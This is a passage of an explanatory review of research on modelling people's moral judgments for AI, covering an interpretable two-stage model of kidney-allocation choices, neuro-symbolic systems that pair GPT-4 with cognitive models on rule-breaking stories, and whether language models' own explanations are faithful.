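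Some participants had no settled procedure. Four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while talking about it. One of these first said that work hours shouldn't count, but then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their answer. A model fitted to such a person's choices would summarise a view that the person was still forming.

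Most of the twenty participants saw a potential use for AI in these decisions, but not all of them wanted it to think as they do. Three worried about their own biases, such as favouring patients with dependents because they were parents themselves, and imagined that an AI would be more objective. An AI that accurately copied their thinking would copy those biases too.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

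In a weighted sum, every year of waiting adds the same amount, even when the patient reaches the range in which people on dialysis tend to die. Each weight also stays the same whatever the other features are, so dependents can't matter for a young patient but not for an old one. The calculation uses only the difference between the two patients, so a choice between no dependents and one is scored the same as a choice between one and two.

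A modeller can fix any one of these faults by adding a feature by hand, such as "has dependents" or "has waited over five years", but the interviews suggest that different people need different additions. A long list of if-then rules might capture more of this variety, though Keswani and colleagues warn that covering every moral situation could take more rules than is feasible. Cousins and colleagues instead have the model learn, for each person, how much each value of each feature counts.

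### Editing, then comparing

Their model works in two stages. First, an *editing rule* for each feature turns its raw value into the amount it contributes. An editing rule might ignore crimes, reduce the number of dependents to "none" or "some", or count the twentieth life-year for less than the second. Second, an *aggregation rule* combines the edited features of both patients into a choice. It might count how many features favour each patient, which is called *tallying*, or decide by the most prominent feature on which they differ. Cousins and colleagues mostly use a rule that adds up each patient's edited values and compares the totals.

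Let h_i be the editing rule for feature i, and H(x, y) the probability that the person chooses patient x over patient y. The model is then

H(x, y) = σ( Σ h_i(x_i) − Σ h_i(y_i) )

where σ is an S-shaped function, such as the logistic function. If every editing rule is a straight line through zero, this is the familiar weighted sum. For someone who asks only whether there are any dependents, the rule for that feature is 0 at none and then jumps to a fixed value for one, two or more.

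An editing rule may also depend on the *context*, a chosen set of other features, written ω. The model could then use one curve for dependents when the patient is young and another when the patient is old. A reader can still check each rule, because it is a small graph that shows how much a given value contributed to the decision.

### From axioms to the model

Cousins and colleagues took this two-stage form from psychological research on how people make comparisons, but they also derive it from axioms, which here are conditions on a person's choice probabilities:

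- *Complementarity*: the order in which the patients appear makes no difference. H(x, y) = 1 − H(y, x).
- *Weak transitivity*: how x fares against y, together with how y fares against z, determines how x fares against z. H(x, z) = f(H(x, y), H(y, z)) for some continuous function f.
- *Codomain span*: for any patient x and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a possible patient y such that H(x, y) = p.
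- *Noninteractive compositionality*: change one feature of x to get y′, a different feature to get y″, and both to get y‴. Then H(x, y′) and H(x, y″) together determine H(x, y‴).
- *Conditionally interactive compositionality*: the same holds as long as neither of the changed features belongs to the context ω.

Complementarity alone places almost no limits on a person's choices. If the possible patients can be listed, some set of scores and some function of the difference between two scores will always reproduce those choices. The proof uses a different power of two as each patient's score. A difference of 6 can only come from 8 and 2, so the difference identifies the pair, and the function can assign that pair the right probability. These scores mean nothing, and they can even reproduce the choices of a person who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

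Weak transitivity and codomain span rule that out. With them, there must be an S-shaped function σ for which

σ⁻¹(H(x, z)) = σ⁻¹(H(x, y)) + σ⁻¹(H(y, z))

σ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a lead in score, so the equation means that leads add up. Suppose σ is the logistic function, and a person chooses x over y with probability 0.73 and y over z with the same probability. Both leads are 1, so x leads z by 2, and the person chooses x over z with probability 0.88. Because leads add up, each patient has a single score, h(x), and H(x, y) = σ(h(x) − h(y)).

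To prove this, Cousins and colleagues break a comparison into a chain of tiny equal steps to show that f gives the same result whichever comparison comes first. They then use an existing theorem about symmetric functions to write f as one function applied to a sum of another function's values. Complementarity and the other conditions imply that these two functions are inverses of each other, σ and σ⁻¹.

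Noninteractive compositionality then makes the score a sum of separate parts, one for each feature, h(x) = Σ h_i(x_i), which is the two-stage model without context. The conditional version lets each part vary with ω. Stronger assumptions give standard models. Linear editing rules give logistic regression if σ is logistic, and probit regression if σ is taken from the normal distribution. Assuming only that more of a feature never counts in the opposite direction gives curves that can flatten or jump but not reverse. For choices among three or more patients, a further theorem shows that if adding another patient never changes the ratio between two patients' chances of being chosen, σ has to be logistic, and the result is the Bradley-Terry rule.

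These theorems describe the form that choice probabilities must take if they satisfy the axioms. They don't show that anybody edits features and adds them up, since a different mental procedure could produce the same probabilities. Codomain span is also an idealisation. In one of the kidney studies, patients had four features with three possible values each. That allows only 81 different patients, far too few to produce every probability between 0 and 1.

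### Shortcuts that go in circles

Giving every patient a single score excludes some of the shortcuts that people described in the interviews. Take the participant who looked at years of life first and at dependents only if the years were close. As an invented example, let "close" mean less than five years apart, and consider three patients:

| | Life-years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Patient X | 20 | 0 |
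| Patient Y | 17 | 1 |
| Patient Z | 14 | 2 |

X and Y would gain a similar number of years, so the kidney goes to Y, who has a dependent. Y and Z would also gain a similar number, so Z gets it over Y. But X would gain six more years than Z, which is too many to count as close, so X gets it over Z. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because Y's score would have to be higher than X's, Z's higher than Y's, and X's higher than Z's.

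An editing rule can't capture how this person ignores small *differences between* patients, because it applies to one patient at a time. An aggregation rule could ignore small differences if it compared each feature separately, but the one that follows from the axioms uses only the totals. Seven of the twenty interviewees dismissed small differences, so this limitation may affect many people.

Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes violate transitivity. They say their axioms describe an ideal, the process a person would prefer to follow without any constraints, and they ask whether ruling out deviations aligns an AI with people's real thinking or with an idealised version of it. The idealised version has an advantage for deciding who gets a kidney, because a hospital can't choose among three candidates if A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone who saw this circle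 might also want to give up the rule that led to it. But the model would then describe a corrected version of the person's thinking, and an explanation should not present that version as how the person decides.

### Recovering rules that the researchers planted

To see whether the model can find shortcuts, Cousins and colleagues generated 1,000 choices from each of five simulated decision-makers who use rules from the interviews.

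DM1 chooses between two patients, A and B. It gives a patient one point each for having more life-years to gain than the other patient, having dependents, and having waited more than six years. It then subtracts B's points from A's, adds random noise from a standard normal distribution, and chooses A if the result is positive. Suppose A would gain more years but has no dependents and has waited two years, while B has a dependent and has waited eight. A scores 1 and B scores 2, so DM1 chooses A only if the noise is greater than 1, which has a probability of 0.16.

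The editing rules fitted to DM1's choices show a jump between no dependents and one, and another after six years of waiting. Neither jump is easy to see in a logistic regression or a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) fitted to the same choices. The two-stage model predicted 76 per cent of DM1's choices, logistic regression 74 and the tree 68. These figures look low because DM1's choices are noisy. Even someone who knew the rules would predict 84 per cent correctly when the patients are one point apart, and 50 per cent when they are tied.

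However, the model does not fit DM1 exactly. DM1 gives the point for life-years to whichever patient has more, however small the difference, and editing each patient's life-years separately cannot reproduce that comparison. DM5 relies entirely on such comparisons, because it only counts how many features favour each patient. Counting can also produce cycles, in which patient A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. DM5 is the only simulated decision-maker for whom the two-stage model did not predict better than both logistic regression and a neural network.

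### Results on real people

The real choices come from two studies in which participants answered about 60 questions a day over ten days. After removing repeated questions, Cousins and colleagues had around 383 answers per person in the first study and 330 in the second. They fitted a separate model to each person, training on 70 per cent of the answers and testing on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. Context could include at most one feature. The table gives the average accuracies. The generalised additive model, a standard statistical tool, also fits a flexible curve to each feature.

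| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated (5 decision-makers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Generalised additive model | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

On the simulated choices, the two-stage model is four points more accurate than logistic regression. With real people, it is one point ahead in one study and no better in the other, while the standard deviation in accuracy between people is five or six points. Cousins and colleagues describe the two models' accuracy as comparable for every participant, so the individual results don't show a group of people whom only the two-stage model can predict. Perhaps most participants don't use thresholds, or their thresholds seldom change which patient they choose.

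The main argument for the model is therefore what it shows about how a person decides. Cousins and colleagues illustrate this with participant P4 from the first study. According to the fitted editing rules, P4 cares most about dependents and alcoholic drinks, and hardly at all about past crimes. Going from no dependents to one matters much more than going from one to two, so the rule is almost a threshold. The years a patient would gain matter only if the patient has no dependents. A logistic regression shows which features matter most to P4, but not the threshold or the interaction. A decision tree shows both but predicts less well.

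If the two-stage model describes P4 correctly, the explanation a patient's family receives would change. Using logistic regression, the hospital would tell them that P4 counts every extra decade of life in a patient's favour, whereas the two-stage model implies that P4 ignores the extra decades of anyone who has dependents.

There are reasons to be careful with the result for P4. The two-stage model predicted 78 per cent of P4's choices and logistic regression predicted 76 per cent. If P4 gave about as many answers as the average participant, each test set had about 115 choices, so the models differed by about two correct predictions. P4 is also much harder to predict than most people in the study. The number of dependents was always 0, 1 or 2, so the evidence for a threshold is that the second dependent counts for less than the first. Steeply diminishing concern for each further dependent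 would look much the same.

The simulations don't fully support this account either. Cousins and colleagues fitted the simulated decision-makers without any context, so they did not test whether the method can recover an interaction like P4's. None of the five simulated decision-makers used a plain weighted sum. Adding one that did would show how often the method finds a threshold that isn't there, and it would be easy to run with about 300 choices, closer to the number real participants provided.

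### The same choices from different steps

Even perfect accuracy would not show that a model follows a person's steps. A person might compare patients by dependents first, by life-years only if dependents are tied, and by waiting time only if both are tied. Each feature takes the value 0, 1 or 2. This person never adds anything up, but a weighted sum with weights of 9, 3 and 1 predicts every choice they make, because life-years and waiting time together can contribute at most 8, while a one-point difference in dependents contributes 9.

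Now suppose A has no dependents but the highest values for life-years and waiting time, and B has one dependent and the lowest values for both. The weighted sum is 8 for A and 9 for B. A hospital that relied on this sum would tell A's family that A lost narrowly. But the person whose judgment the hospital was modelling would never have looked at A's life-years or waiting time.

*Decision landscapes*, an article on tracking people's hand movements as they choose, makes the general point that the outcomes of decisions only loosely constrain the processes behind them. It concludes that researchers should also test theories of decision-making against measurements of the process.

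More choices would still help in many cases. A weighted sum and a threshold on dependents give different answers to some questions, and a researcher can ask those questions deliberately instead of waiting for random pairs to include them. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which argues for AI that reasons as its users do, suggests changing the features that a person says are important and checking whether the person's choices change accordingly. That could settle whether P4 really disregards life-years when there are dependents, but it could not distinguish the person who checks features in order from the 9-3-1 weighted sum, because those two agree on every possible pair.

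### Watching people decide

Reaction times could distinguish people who add up the weights from people who stop at the first difference. Someone who adds up the weights should take longer when the totals are close, such as 9 against 8, than when they are far apart, such as 18 against 0 for a choice between two dependents and none with all else equal. Someone who stops at the first difference should take about the same time on both choices.

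The kidney studies apparently recorded the response times needed for such a test. One of the models that Cousins and colleagues compare is a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates until it is strong enough to trigger a choice, and fitting it requires the time taken on each question. The model predicted 89 and 88 per cent of choices in the two studies, but they don't report whether the times fit the editing rules.

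*Process tracing* records what people do while making a decision. On an information board, for instance, every feature stays hidden until the participant uncovers it, so a person who decides based on dependents alone should often uncover that feature and stop. Eye-tracking records where people look and for how long. Both methods show which information people attend to, but someone can look at a feature and then disregard it.

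Mouse-tracking records how the cursor moves towards one option or the other while a person is deciding. *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?* describes its use with people choosing between two divisions of money, one with a larger total and the other more equal and better for the worst-off. *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* applies it to moral scenarios and notes that researchers have very rarely used it in this domain, possibly because participants must read whole sentences first. Kidney choices should be easier to track because each patient is described by just a short list of values.

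### Asking people to recognise themselves

Another approach is to ask people how they decided and compare their answers with a fitted model. Psychologists disagree about how accurate such reports are. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which tests whether language models can report how much weight they give each factor in a choice, cites more recent studies in which people do this accurately.

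The most detailed of these, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), concerns non-moral choices. In three studies with 300 recruits each, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, with nine attributes per option. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which shortcuts they had used. Morris and colleagues fitted several models to each person's choices, some that added up all the weighted attributes and others that took shortcuts. Only 40 per cent of participants used the full weighted sum.

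Participants knew their weights well. The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies about homes, and 0.57 in the study about films. They were less accurate about their shortcuts. On a standardised scale where 1 would be a perfect match, the relationship between reported and fitted values was between 0.52 and 0.74 for weights but only between 0.22 and 0.27 for shortcuts. Self-reports therefore give weaker support for the shortcuts, which most need confirming because displaying them is the model's main appeal.

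Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to other people and paid them for accurately describing how that participant decided. These observers were less accurate than the participants, so people seem to know something about how they decide beyond what they could infer from their choices.

The same design would work for kidney allocation, but moral choices may be harder to report honestly. People might not admit, or even notice, that a patient's weight influenced them, whereas few would mind admitting that they picked a home for its kitchen. Also, when interviewers in the kidney interviews asked participants which strategies matched their own, many confused the strategy they used with the one they would recommend as a policy.

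A simpler test is to ask people to pick out their own fitted model from a set of decoys. The decoys are needed because any list of sensible considerations about kidneys might look familiar. They could include the model fitted to another person who makes similar choices, or a logistic regression fitted to the participant's own choices. If P4 reliably picked the graph in which life-years stop counting once there are dependents, and observers who had seen only P4's choices could not do so, that would be good evidence that the graph captures P4's thinking.

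In the 2026 paper, Keswani and colleagues treat how to measure cognitive fidelity as an open problem. They propose combining self-reports, targeted questions and process tracing, and trusting a model more when these methods agree. They note that the methods may conflict. For example, a hiring manager might sincerely value varied educational backgrounds but keep choosing graduates of elite universities. Keswani and colleagues would show the manager the conflict and ask whether to change the model or the decision. This is a reasonable way to build an AI that the manager endorses, but a model revised this way no longer describes how the manager chose before.

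How closely a model needs to follow someone's thinking depends on what people want from it. Keswani and colleagues cite research on military medics, who were willing to let a colleague with a different tolerance for personal risk make triage decisions for them. But medics who ignore group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favours their own group. By analogy, P4 might accept a model that places their threshold slightly wrong, but would not accept one that makes hidden use of a feature they reject.

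Keswani and colleagues also surveyed 150 people in the United States about three kinds of AI, all equally accurate. The first could not accurately explain its decisions, the second could but its reasoning might feel foreign, and the third explained itself accurately and mirrored "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem". In five of sixteen areas, including advice on moral dilemmas and the allocation of medical resources, most participants preferred the third. The wording makes it hard to tell how much participants want an AI to reason as they do, since a thoughtful, informed person may well reason better. Some may want the idealised process that Cousins and colleagues describe, and be happy for the AI to leave out their own shortcuts.

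A project listed by the John Templeton Foundation aims to write down each participant's moral reasoning as an "algorithmic moral grammar", a formal model that predicts the person's choices across situations and shows how they make them. The researchers are collecting decisions in hundreds of dilemmas, along with guided audio journals and questionnaires about values. The journals and questionnaires could provide a check on the fitted models that choices alone can't, but the project is still in progress and its description gives no results.

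## Can such models judge cases described in ordinary language?

The models in the last two sections all start from a table in which somebody has already entered that patient B has two dependents. Suppose the hospital instead has a letter explaining that B is bringing up her late sister's sons, one of whom is nineteen and has a part-time job. The weights can't be used to decide whether B has two dependents, one, or none, because they can only be applied once that number has been entered.

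In COMETH, the system that judged the farmer who shot a stranger, a language model turns the story into features before the interpretable part of the system takes over. Much of the research on this approach uses cases about breaking everyday rules, where the relevant facts vary so much that nobody could list them all beforehand.

### When people accept cutting in line

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against cutting in line. They wrote 25 short scenarios set at a deli, an airport security check and a bathroom. In each one, someone has a reason to go straight to the front, such as a dropped soup spoon or a flight that leaves in twenty minutes.

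The researchers recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read the scenarios for one location and said whether cutting in line was acceptable. They also rated, from −50 to 50, how much worse or better off cutting would leave the person who cut, the first, middle and last person in line, and the whole line. Finally, they were asked how people who come to the deli would fare if everyone in this situation cut in line.

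Awad and colleagues coded one more feature themselves, whether the person cutting in line wants the main service the line exists to provide. This is a rough measure of the rule's purpose. Someone who only needs a spoon isn't taking another customer's turn to order food.

The share of people who accepted cutting in line rose gradually from one scenario to the next, so no simple rule fits the answers. If people followed "never cut", or "cut only if you don't want the main service", nearly everyone would agree about each scenario. Acceptance fell as the consequences for the people in line got worse, and it was most closely related to answers to the question about everyone in the same situation. The benefit to the person cutting made no clear difference. Awad and colleagues conclude that people combine quick rules with slower reasoning about consequences and about what everyone could agree to.

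The airport setting itself affected judgments, which the researchers take as a sign that people sometimes apply a rule without doing the slower reasoning. *Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that in two other dilemmas, people went beyond a general rule more often when the stakes were higher. Ideally, a model of how people judge would also include this switch between applying a rule and reasoning further.

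The same people gave both the ratings and the judgments, so someone who already disapproved of a line-cutter may have rated the consequences as worse. Half the participants gave their ratings first and half gave their judgments first, and the order made no significant difference to the judgments in any scenario. This shows that giving the ratings first did not change people's judgments, but not that the ratings describe the reasons for those judgments.

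### What if everyone felt free to do that?

The question about everyone in the same situation comes from earlier work on *universalization*, judging an action by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) turned this into a formula in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. They specify "felt free to" because becoming a dentist would be wrong under the cruder test, "What if everyone did that?" Everyone is already free to become a dentist, and this does no harm because few people want to.

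The main example is a lake where twenty vacationers fish. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, no harm results, but if more than seven do, the fish die out by the end of the summer. John would like to use the hook. Is it acceptable for him to do so?

The formula compares two imagined worlds. In one, nobody uses the hook. In the other, all n people who want to use it do so. U is the total benefit to everyone at the lake:

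P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

The number τ sets how strongly the difference between the two worlds affects the judgment, and β sets which way people lean when there is no difference. In an invented example, the twenty vacationers get 20 units of benefit with the old hooks. Each new hook adds half a unit as long as the fish survive, but the vacationers get nothing if the fish population collapses. In this example, τ is 0.2 and β is −1.

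| People who want the hook | U(0) − U(n) | Probability of judging it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 − 21 = −1 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 20 − 0 = 20 | 0.05 |

If nobody else switches, John's own effect on the lake is the same in both rows. A model based only on this effect would compare 20 with 20.5 and give a probability of 0.75 no matter how many other people were interested. Levine and colleagues varied that number and made it clear to participants that the other interested people would not use the hook. They report that the results ruled out models based on actual outcomes or on a fixed rule.

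People also accept this kind of reasoning as an explanation. In another study, participants read about violations such as taking more fish than is sustainable and marked which reasons convincingly explained why the act was wrong. In cases of this type, participants accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77 per cent of responses, unfairness in 32 per cent, and harm to someone in 20 per cent. A system that used the formula could therefore explain to John, accurately and in terms he could recognise, that his hook would do no damage by itself but that nine other people want one too.

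But someone has to supply U and n to use the formula. The fishing story includes the thresholds, but a story about a man at a deli counter doesn't include how many other people would like to do what he is doing.

### A language model reads and a cognitive model judges

Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum presented a way of filling in such values at a 2023 workshop and in a 2024 conference paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*. "Neuro-symbolic" means that a neural network is combined with a model whose variables have readable meanings. Here the network is the language model GPT-4, which reads a story and answers questions about it. The other model calculates the judgment from those answers.

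They tried three versions. In the first, GPT-4 lists the features that matter across a set of stories, chooses a scale for each feature, and rates every story. In the second, the features come from psychological studies such as the one on lines. Both versions fit a weighted sum of the features to people's judgments. The third uses the same features as the second, but where psychologists have built a model for that kind of case, it puts GPT-4's feature values into that model.

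Take the customer who walks into the deli, is diabetic and urgently needs sugar. In the first step, GPT-4 receives the story and questions like those in the line study. Suppose it answers −5 for the effect on the people in line and −2 for the effect if everyone in this situation cut in line. In the second step, a weighted sum predicts the share of people who would accept it. With invented weights:

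share = 0.95 + 0.01 × (−5) + 0.02 × (−2) = 0.86

In the real data, 88 per cent of 86 participants accepted it. A customer who only wants a sandwich might get −10 and −35, which gives 0.15. The system can cite the second number to explain the difference. Few customers ever urgently need sugar, so letting all of those who do go first would barely delay the others, whereas almost everyone at a deli wants a sandwich.

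For another group of stories, psychologists had already built a model. A stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's property without permission, for instance by painting the mailbox blue or breaking all the windows. The model gives the probability that people accept the deal:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × cost)))

Here GPT-4 only has to estimate the cost, which is the money needed to reverse the damage. β is the number of dollars the stranger must offer per dollar of damage for people to be evenly split. If β were 3, an offer of $3,000 for $1,000 of damage would split them evenly.

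### Where the twenty points came from

The workshop abstract reports that the method improved on the previous best result on the MoralExceptQA benchmark by 20 points of F1 and 18 points of accuracy. Most of that improvement came from using a newer language model.

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduces MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 stories: 66 about lines, 54 about Hank, and 28 about a summer camp that bans jumping into the pool with a big splash. The camp stories test whether a system can handle a rule that is new to it. The ban is meant either to keep the children's art dry or to keep noise from distracting them, and the stories vary the reasons for breaking it. In one, a bee is attacking a girl who needs to get into the water quickly, and 70 per cent of participants said she could jump. A system has to predict whether most participants accepted breaking the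 rule, as they did in 39 per cent of the stories. All the participants lived in the United States.

The F1 score for an answer combines how often a system is right when it gives that answer with how many of the cases where that answer is correct it identifies. The benchmark's F1 is the average of the scores for both answers, weighted by how common each answer is. Always answering "no" gets 61 per cent accuracy but an F1 of only 46. The best system in 2022 was InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, using a prompting method called MoralCoT. The language model first answers questions about what the rule is for and who would gain or lose if someone broke it, then gives a verdict.

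| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Average error in predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.5 | 66.1% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 with MoralCoT | 67.0 | 72.1% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 alone | 83.2 | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4's own features, weighted sum | 83.6 | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Features from psychology, values from GPT-4, psychologists' models | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Features from psychology, values from people, psychologists' models | 88.3 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

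GPT-4 alone scored 18.7 points of F1 above the previous record. Adding the readable model raised F1 by about one more point and lowered accuracy by a fraction of a point, while GPT-4's own score varied by about four points with the wording of the question. The readable model therefore barely changed how many verdicts were right, which is a good result for anyone who wants an explanation that follows the calculation. Taking GPT-4 through the MoralCoT questions in ordinary language, by contrast, made it perform much worse.

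The accuracies in the last three rows are impossible with 148 stories, but they match 105, 106 and 111 correct answers out of 126, so Kwon and colleagues may have left some stories out for these methods. If so, the two versions that use GPT-4's values differ by one correct answer.

The readable models look better in the last column, which measures how far a prediction was from the share of participants who accepted breaking the rule. GPT-4 alone was off by 29 percentage points on average, and the combined systems by 10 or 11. Predicting this share matters for explanation because it is useful to know whether people are nearly unanimous or evenly split. However, the researchers fitted the weighted sums to people's judgments, while GPT-4 alone was not fitted to them, and the main text doesn't mention setting aside any stories for testing. A fairer comparison would adjust GPT-4's raw answers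 to the same judgments and then test every method on new stories.

The fishing hook cases are better evidence for the readable part. GPT-4 alone got 50 per cent of them right, and its answers did not change with the number of people interested in the hook. When GPT-4 instead supplied the values for the universalization formula, the combined system got every case right, and the average error fell from 0.44 to 0.13. A readable model seems most useful when people reason in a way that the language model doesn't reproduce by itself.

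Morlat and colleagues report a larger benefit for COMETH. It predicted the most common judgment in about 60 per cent of scenarios, against about 30 per cent for the same language models working alone. The improvement is less impressive than it looks because there are three possible answers, so random guessing would get about a third right, which is more than the baseline did. That baseline is also hard to reconcile with their remark that one of these models, Llama-8B, scored between 41 and 64 per cent depending on the prompt.

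### Mistakes made before the arithmetic

Suppose the language model mistakes the diabetic customer for someone who just wants something sweet. It might still answer −5 for the effect on the people in line, but −30 for the effect if everyone in this situation did the same. The predicted share then falls from 0.86 to 0.30, and the system tells the customer to wait. As with COMETH's "Armed attacker", the explanation correctly reports the calculation, in which the second feature counted 0.60 against cutting in line, but misrepresents the story.

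Jin and colleagues looked for such errors by checking InstructGPT's answers about who loses, who gains, and whether an action respects the rule's purpose. Its F1 score was 55 on losses, 44 on gains, and 37 on the rule's purpose, worse than the 42 for random answers. When they asked it for explanations, about 7 per cent contained factual misunderstandings. In one, it called a girl disrespectful for cutting the line, though she did it to say thank you.

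Language models newer than InstructGPT also miss moral concerns in text. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compares their labels with people's on a collection of Reddit posts. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 45 per cent of the posts that people had marked as concerning authority, and GPT-4o mini missed 76 per cent. For posts about care, Sonnet 4 missed 26 per cent. People disagree about such labels too, so not every miss is a mistake. But an omission is harder to notice than a wrong value, because a feature that never reaches the readable model doesn't appear in the explanation.

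The wording of a language model's instructions can also cause it to omit details. COMETH first has a language model reduce each scenario to its main action. When a doctor "performs euthanasia", the model keeps that phrase under one set of instructions but returns only "Administer" under another, which asks for one word. Morlat and colleagues attribute most of the variation in COMETH's results to how informative the extracted features were.

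A language model's estimates can also be too accurate to predict people's judgments. GPT-4's estimates of the benefits at the lake matched the experimenters' calculations exactly, whereas people thought things would start to get worse as the number of hook users approached the threshold. People also tended to overestimate the cost of repairing property. The readable models describe how people use their own estimates, so giving them GPT-4's more accurate ones made the predictions worse. A hospital would surely want the correct figures, but it should then present the result as what people would probably think if they had those figures, not as what they actually think.

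### Deciding what to look for

Even a reader that makes no mistakes must be told which questions to answer about a case. If the hospital asks how many children each patient has, the answer for B is none. If it asks how many people rely on each patient's care, the answer for B may be two, and that could be enough for her to get the kidney. Whoever writes the question makes a moral decision about whose needs count, before anyone decides how much weight to give the answer.

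Awad and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their coding. They treat buying something as the deli's main service, so they count a customer who wants a soda as asking for the main service, but not one who wants tap water. Someone else might count any help from the cashier as the main service, in which case both customers would be asking for it. Their rating questions also cover everyone in line but not the cashier, who has to deal with the interruption.

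Some questions require the language model to make most of the moral judgment itself. To estimate what would happen if "everyone in this situation" cut in line, it has to choose how to describe the situation. The situation could be needing sugar urgently because of diabetes, having any medical problem, or feeling strongly that one shouldn't have to wait. The broader the description, the worse the predicted outcome. This is also an old objection to Kant's version of universalization. The readable model then multiplies a number that already reflects much of the final judgment.

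The language model's part is easier to check if it is limited to plain facts, such as whether the customer is diabetic. Morlat and colleagues ask for features of this kind. But then the readable model needs a weight for every fact that might matter, which general questions about harm and purpose were supposed to avoid.

### Letting people correct the reading

The obvious remedy is to show people the features next to the story and let them correct any mistakes before the system calculates anything. B could object that her nephews count as dependents, and the diabetic customer could point out that this isn't about a craving, without either of them needing to understand how the language model works.

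The MoralExceptQA results give a rough idea of how much it might help to have people correct GPT-4's values. When people supplied the values instead of GPT-4, accuracy rose from 84.1 to 88.1 per cent, or five more correct stories if there were 126. But those people rated the stories from scratch. Someone shown a finished list may well accept it, particularly if the numbers look reasonable, and would have to think of any missing facts themselves. None of these studies tested whether readers catch mistakes. A straightforward experiment would be to plant errors in some lists, leave a relevant fact out of others, and count how many people notice with and without the story in front of them.

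The system could also read each story several times, with different instructions or different language models, and send it to a person when the answers differ. Morlat and colleagues' results suggest that different models would give different answers. They scored how well their groups of actions matched the intended groups, with 1 for a perfect match. Under the same instructions, three language models scored 0.75, 0.79 and 0.87. However, agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct if the models learned from similar text and tend to make the same mistakes.

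A hospital could make the reading of cases more predictable by publishing a fixed list of questions that defines terms such as "dependent". This would suit kidney allocation, where similar cases recur. It would work less well for cutting in line at the deli, where the next person may have a reason that the questions don't cover.

### Scoring the words themselves

Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral Association Graph*, avoid using a language model to read at all. Their model relies on a large collection of word associations, in which people saw a word and gave the first words that came to mind. The English part covers more than 12,000 words, with about a hundred people responding to each. Ramezani and Xu take a list of 1,705 morally loaded words and calculate what fraction of the responses are on it:

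score = responses that are moral words / all responses

If 15 of 100 responses to "cigarette" were words like "bad" or "killer", the word's score would be 0.15. No model has to be trained, and anyone can look up the responses behind a score.

For topics in the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, these scores did better than every alternative except GPT-4 at tracking how strongly people moralise each topic. Ramezani and Xu score a whole text by averaging the scores of its words. On Reddit posts, these averages had a correlation of 0.48 with people's labels for whether a post had moral content, against 0.38 for GPT-4. An older method based on which words occur in similar contexts did better than both, at 0.52. Ramezani and Xu apparently scored the texts word by word for the language models too, which would have prevented GPT-4 from reading whole sentences.

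The model can also list words that may explain why people see something as a moral issue. For "cigarette" these include "cancer", "unhealthy" and "stink", which fit psychologists' accounts of how smoking became a moral matter. To evaluate the lists, Ramezani and Xu compared them with GPT-4's. The overlap was small, with an F1 of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result is hard to interpret, since GPT-4's lists are not a record of people's reasons either.

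The approach is also limited to three languages, and it did worst in Latin American Spanish, possibly because the list of moral words was machine-translated. The more basic limit is that it measures whether something is morally relevant, not whether it is right or wrong. Because it averages over words, it also gives "the farmer shot the stranger" and "the stranger shot the farmer" the same score.

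## Do language models' own explanations do the job instead?

A language model that can read the letter about B's nephews can also recommend who should get the kidney and explain why in a paragraph. A's family might find that explanation easier to follow than a table of weights. On the stories about breaking everyday rules, GPT-4 alone predicted 84 per cent of majority verdicts, and adding a readable model hardly changed the figure. A separate model of moral judgment can therefore seem unnecessary.

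Suppose the language model recommends B and writes that B is bringing up two boys who have already lost their mother. The family could ask three different things about this explanation:

- Does the answer match? People might choose A.
- Do the stated reasons match? People might choose B too, but because B has waited longer.
- Did the stated reasons produce the answer? The language model might have recommended B even if there had been no boys.

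Researchers can compare a language model's answers and reasons with people's to see whether they match. This comparison cannot show whether the model's explanation is faithful, that is, whether the boys influenced the recommendation. A language model learns from many moral arguments, so it could give a reason that usually accompanies a verdict, regardless of how it reached that verdict.

### The same verdict for different reasons

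*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models' moral verdicts and reasons with people's. The study used 500 short items from ETHICS, a widely used benchmark of moral judgments, with 100 each on commonsense morality, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people and all seven models judged each item. For the commonsense items, any person or model that judged an action wrong also chose one or more reasons from a list of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect.

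Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict as the majority of human annotators on 88.9 per cent of items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7 and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3. The annotators agreed with each other 88.1 per cent of the time, although matching a majority is usually easier than matching one other person.

For the principles, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of choices:

overlap = principles that both chose / principles that either chose

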